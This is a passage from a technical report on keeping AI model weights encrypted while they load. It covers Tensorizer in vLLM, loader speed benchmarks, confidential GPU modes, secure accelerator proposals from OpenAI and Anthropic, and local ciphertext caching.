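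The way vLLM gets the key can undo much of the protection. Version 0.9.0 reads the key from a file on a local path or in S3. If both the key and the weights are in S3, vLLM fetches them with the same credentials, so a thief who obtains those credentials can download both the encrypted model and its key.

In a confidential VM, it is better for the attestation client to write the key to a small tmpfs without swap that only the server's account can read. The client deletes the key file once vLLM has loaded the model, so every restart needs a new key release. A developer can avoid the key file with a custom loader, because Tensorizer itself accepts a key from memory.

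### Run:ai Model Streamer

NVIDIA's Run:ai Model Streamer, also open source, reads ordinary safetensors files and works with vLLM. Several threads read tensors into a buffer in CPU memory while the GPU copies tensors that have already arrived. The streamer can read from local disks, network file systems and cloud storage.

NVIDIA compared it with Tensorizer and vLLM's default loader for safetensors. The test model was Llama 3 8B, a 15 GB language model, on an Amazon server using one A10G GPU. NVIDIA tried different numbers of threads and used the best result for each program:

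| Storage | Default loader | Tensorizer | Model Streamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD rated at 1,000 MiB/s | 48.0 s | 16.1 s | 14.3 s |
| SSD rated at 4,000 MiB/s | 47.0 s | 10.4 s | 7.5 s |
| Amazon S3 | Not supported | 37.4 s | 4.9 s |

The default loader read the model at only about 0.3 GB per second on both SSDs, so the disk wasn't limiting its speed. The other two programs were much faster because they read with several threads.

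The difference in loading speed from S3 matters to an owner who wants encryption. At the speeds NVIDIA measured, Qwen3-32B would take about 21 seconds to load with Model Streamer and 163 seconds with Tensorizer. In the full startup test from S3, vLLM was ready after 23 seconds with Model Streamer and 65 seconds with Tensorizer.

NVIDIA was testing its own product in this comparison, and it used Tensorizer 2.9.0 and vLLM 0.5.5, both now old. *Breaking the Ice* found the opposite order in its vLLM tests. Tensorizer was fastest for all four models, apparently taking 53% to 60% as long as the default loader, while Model Streamer gave only moderate gains. The results probably depend on the storage and software versions, so they don't establish a general winner.

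NVIDIA describes no decryption feature in Model Streamer. Model Streamer can read files that S3 has encrypted, but not a safetensors file that the owner has encrypted as a whole. If only the tensors are encrypted, as in CryptoTensors, it would presumably copy the ciphertext to the GPU, and the model would produce nonsense.

The CPU buffer would be a natural place to add decryption, but a developer would have to change the library. For local files, an operator can instead have the library read from a decrypting mount, then unmount it once the model has loaded.

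### Direct transfer from storage to the GPU

Fastsafetensors is another library for loading ordinary safetensors files faster. Zhu and colleagues attribute its speed to reading data in the background and mapping tensors in parallel. Both techniques depend on a readable header that shows where each tensor begins.

Fastsafetensors can also use GPUDirect Storage, NVIDIA's method for moving data from a drive or network card straight into GPU memory. The CPU arranges the transfer, but the data doesn't pass through CPU memory. Skipping that copy makes loading faster, but CPU memory is where Tensorizer and CryptoTensors decrypt weights.

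With direct transfer, the data has to be decrypted before it leaves storage or after it reaches the GPU. A self-encrypting SSD can decrypt it inside the drive, but this has the same limits as other storage-side encryption. A dm-crypt volume doesn't work with direct transfer because the CPU decrypts it.

An operator who wants direct transfer may therefore decrypt the model to a local file first. Loading from that file would be fast, but the server would again have a complete plaintext model on its disk, with all the problems of deleting it.

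A GPU program could in principle decrypt the tensors after a direct transfer. GPUs suit this work because AES-CTR can process many blocks independently. But the program needs the key, and if the ordinary server process supplies it, an intruder in that process can take it. The owner then gains speed but little additional security. The advantage over decrypting on the CPU is much larger if the GPU can obtain the key without revealing it to the server.

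Direct transfer also conflicts with the isolation of a GPU in confidential mode, because a drive or network card would need to write into memory that the GPU normally closes to other devices. Operators of confidential VMs are safer assuming that the data will pass through the CPU unless their exact hardware is documented to support direct transfer.

### The protected link between CPU and GPU

A confidential VM sends data to an ordinary GPU as it does to a disk, through shared memory that the host can read. Without further protection, the host could read the whole model as it loads.

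NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, address this with a confidential mode. Loading a tensor then works as follows:

1. When the guest starts, the driver and the GPU authenticate each other's messages and agree on session keys for the link.
2. The server decrypts a tensor from the model file in protected guest memory.
3. The driver encrypts the tensor again with a session key and places the ciphertext in the bounce buffer, which the host can access.
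4. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks and decrypts it, and writes the weights to its protected memory.

The encryption in step 3 is separate from the encryption of the model file. The driver encrypts everything that crosses the link, even if the model is public, using keys that last only for the session. Turning on confidential mode doesn't encrypt the weights in storage. The server removes the model file's encryption before sending the weights to the GPU, so that encryption doesn't protect them on the way.

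On Hopper, this second encryption runs on the guest's processor and can limit the transfer speed. If the guest encrypts 4 GB per second, a plausible rate for an early H100 system, the 65.5 GB of Qwen3-32B takes about 16 seconds to cross the link, compared with 1.3 seconds over a direct connection at 50 GB per second. The slowdown mainly affects loading and servers that keep moving weights between CPU and GPU, because the GPU can use weights already in its memory without decrypting them again.

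Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, supports the TDISP protocol, which lets an approved GPU read the guest's protected memory directly while the hardware at each end encrypts the link. This removes the bounce buffer and the driver's encryption, so loading should come much closer to its normal speed.

A Blackwell GPU alone doesn't guarantee this improvement, because the processor, firmware, hypervisor and guest software must all support it. NVIDIA's release notes still describe a bounce buffer for one Blackwell configuration. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, June 2025) described the features for sharing encrypted host memory with accelerators as not yet well established. An operator whose plans depend on fast confidential loading should time the loading of a full-size model on the actual system with confidential mode on and off.

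### Keeping the weights encrypted until they reach the accelerator

OpenAI proposed six security measures in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024). The first is trusted computing for AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run models. OpenAI wanted accelerators to prove their identity and state, and weights to stay encrypted until the system loads them onto the GPU. It also wanted owners to be able to encrypt weights for particular GPUs, so that no other GPU could decrypt them.

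This would protect against a takeover of the host or the storage, but OpenAI described confidential computing for GPUs as "still nascent" and said it needed more investment to reach the scale of large language models. It also warned that GPU versions would probably have flaws, since researchers had found vulnerabilities in the CPU versions.

The confidential inference paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes the design in more detail. In the strictest version, the accelerator either creates the decryption key or gets it from a key service that checks the accelerator's attestation. The CPU only passes along ciphertext, so the programs on the host don't need a protected environment. The accelerator must also turn off debugging and performance measurement while it works, because they could reveal the weights.

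Much less software could leak the weights in this design than in the usual confidential VM. A bug in the guest kernel or the inference server's Python code would no longer expose the weights directly. The accelerator's firmware could still expose them, and so could a GPU program that copies weights into its output, so the owner would also need to control which programs the accelerator runs.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider accelerators without confidential features. The system can allow only the protected environment on the CPU to use the accelerator, but the weights still cross the link between them unencrypted. They say this approach isn't airtight and may be open to some side-channel attacks.

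Anthropic describes a practical design for accelerators that don't fully support confidential computing. A small loader runs in its own virtual machine, decrypts the weights, and sends them to the accelerator. Most of the inference server runs outside this virtual machine and treats the loader as a "virtual accelerator". The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires review by several engineers.

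With Tensorizer and the other loaders, the inference server holds the plaintext weights, so an intruder who takes over the server can read them. In Anthropic's design, the intruder would also have to break into the loader or get a harmful program signed. Anthropic also suggests limiting how fast data can leave machines that hold plaintext weights.

The design gives less protection against the company that runs the machines. Because encrypted memory sharing wasn't ready, Anthropic said it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. It was working on its own implementation but called it early research and didn't promise a product.

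### What products support in 2026

Owners can already buy or install most of the parts for decrypting weights in a confidential VM and sending them to a GPU over an encrypted link. Decrypting the owner's file on the GPU itself is still mainly a proposal.

| Software or design | Can it decrypt weights the owner encrypted? | Where? |
|---|---|---|
| Tensorizer, alone or in vLLM | Yes | CPU memory |
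| CryptoTensors | Yes | CPU memory |
| Run:ai Model Streamer | No documented feature | |
| Fastsafetensors | No, it expects ordinary safetensors files | |
| NVIDIA's confidential VM design | Yes, with software the owner supplies | CPU memory in the guest |
| Anthropic's loader | Yes, in the design | CPU memory of a separate VM |
| Accelerator-only design | Yes, in the design | Accelerator |

Several technology companies have launched private AI clouds, which are meant to keep user requests secret even from the operator. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute as examples, and puts the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch such systems by mid-2027 at about 70%. It also argues that these systems could restrict decrypted weights to the protected environment. That seems right in principle, but a service can keep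 requests private without protecting its weights this way, so a customer or auditor would need to ask about the weights separately.

For most owners, Tensorizer with encryption is the closest available option to keeping a model encrypted until it reaches the GPU. The plaintext weights are briefly in CPU memory, so the owner needs a confidential VM and a GPU in confidential mode to hide them from the host operator. The server may also copy weights out of the GPU later. For example, vLLM's lighter sleep mode moves them to CPU memory, and compilation can write a copy to disk.

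### Fetching again or keeping the ciphertext

A server that streams from remote storage has to fetch the whole model again each time it restarts. The table gives the time for the 61 GiB of Qwen3-32B at two download speeds. The first, 1 GB per second, is close to Tensorizer's results over HTTP. The second, 2 GB per second, is the speed per GPU that CoreWeave's *Benchmark Results* gives for the company's object storage. The example assumes four processor cores for decryption and a Hopper link that carries 4 GB per second.

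| Step | At 1 GB/s | At 2 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ciphertext | 66 s | 33 s |
| Decrypt it | 13 s | 13 s |
| Send the weights over the encrypted link | 16 s | 16 s |
| Total, one step after another | 95 s | 62 s |
| Total, if the steps fully overlap | About 66 s | About 33 s |

Even with no overlap, streaming at 1 GB per second takes less time than the decrypt-to-file example, which spent 131 seconds writing the plaintext to disk and reading it back. Streaming skips both steps and leaves no plaintext file to clean up.

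Real loads may take longer than this arithmetic suggests. *FlashBoot* (2026) timed loaders moving 217 GB of weights, already in memory, to each GPU. The connection could have moved them in about 1.2 seconds, but the loaders took 45 to 67 seconds, mostly because they allocated and copied every tensor separately. At the same overall rate, Qwen3-32B would take 14 to 20 seconds even with no storage delay. *FlashBoot* instead arranges the weights in one continuous block so they can move in a single large transfer.

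A local ciphertext cache avoids most of the repeated network traffic. If the server can read its local disk at 4 GB per second, it fetches the encrypted model in about 16 seconds, saving 50 seconds per start over the slower network and 16 seconds over the faster one. In the vLLM test by Zhu and colleagues, the server spent another 218 seconds on startup after loading a model of this size, so an operator with fast storage may hardly notice the difference for one server.

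The cache becomes much more useful when many servers start together. Ten servers fetching Qwen3-32B download 655 GB. If they share a connection of 1 GB per second, this takes almost 11 minutes, while ten servers with local caches can start in parallel. The cache also helps during a storage outage, although each server still needs the key service. If a cloud provider charges $0.09 per GB for outgoing traffic, each remote start costs about $5.90.

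The cache has to store the Tensorizer file in encrypted form so that the disk holds only ciphertext. The operator can save the encrypted file to a local disk and give Tensorizer that path, or run a web proxy on the machine that caches the encrypted file.

The host operator usually gains little from a ciphertext cache, because the same ciphertext already crosses the host's network on every start. But anyone who later obtains the disk gets a complete encrypted model, which they can read if the key ever leaks. The cache also makes it easier for the host to give the guest an old version of the model. That version may still pass every other check, so the guest should compare its hash with that of the version the owner currently approves.

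When an owner withdraws a model, the operator should delete the cached files and the key service should stop releasing the decryption key. For most services, caching the ciphertext locally therefore seems better than fetching it again at every start. An owner whose model might attract a patient, well-funded thief could reasonably accept slower starts to keep even the ciphertext off the machine's disks.
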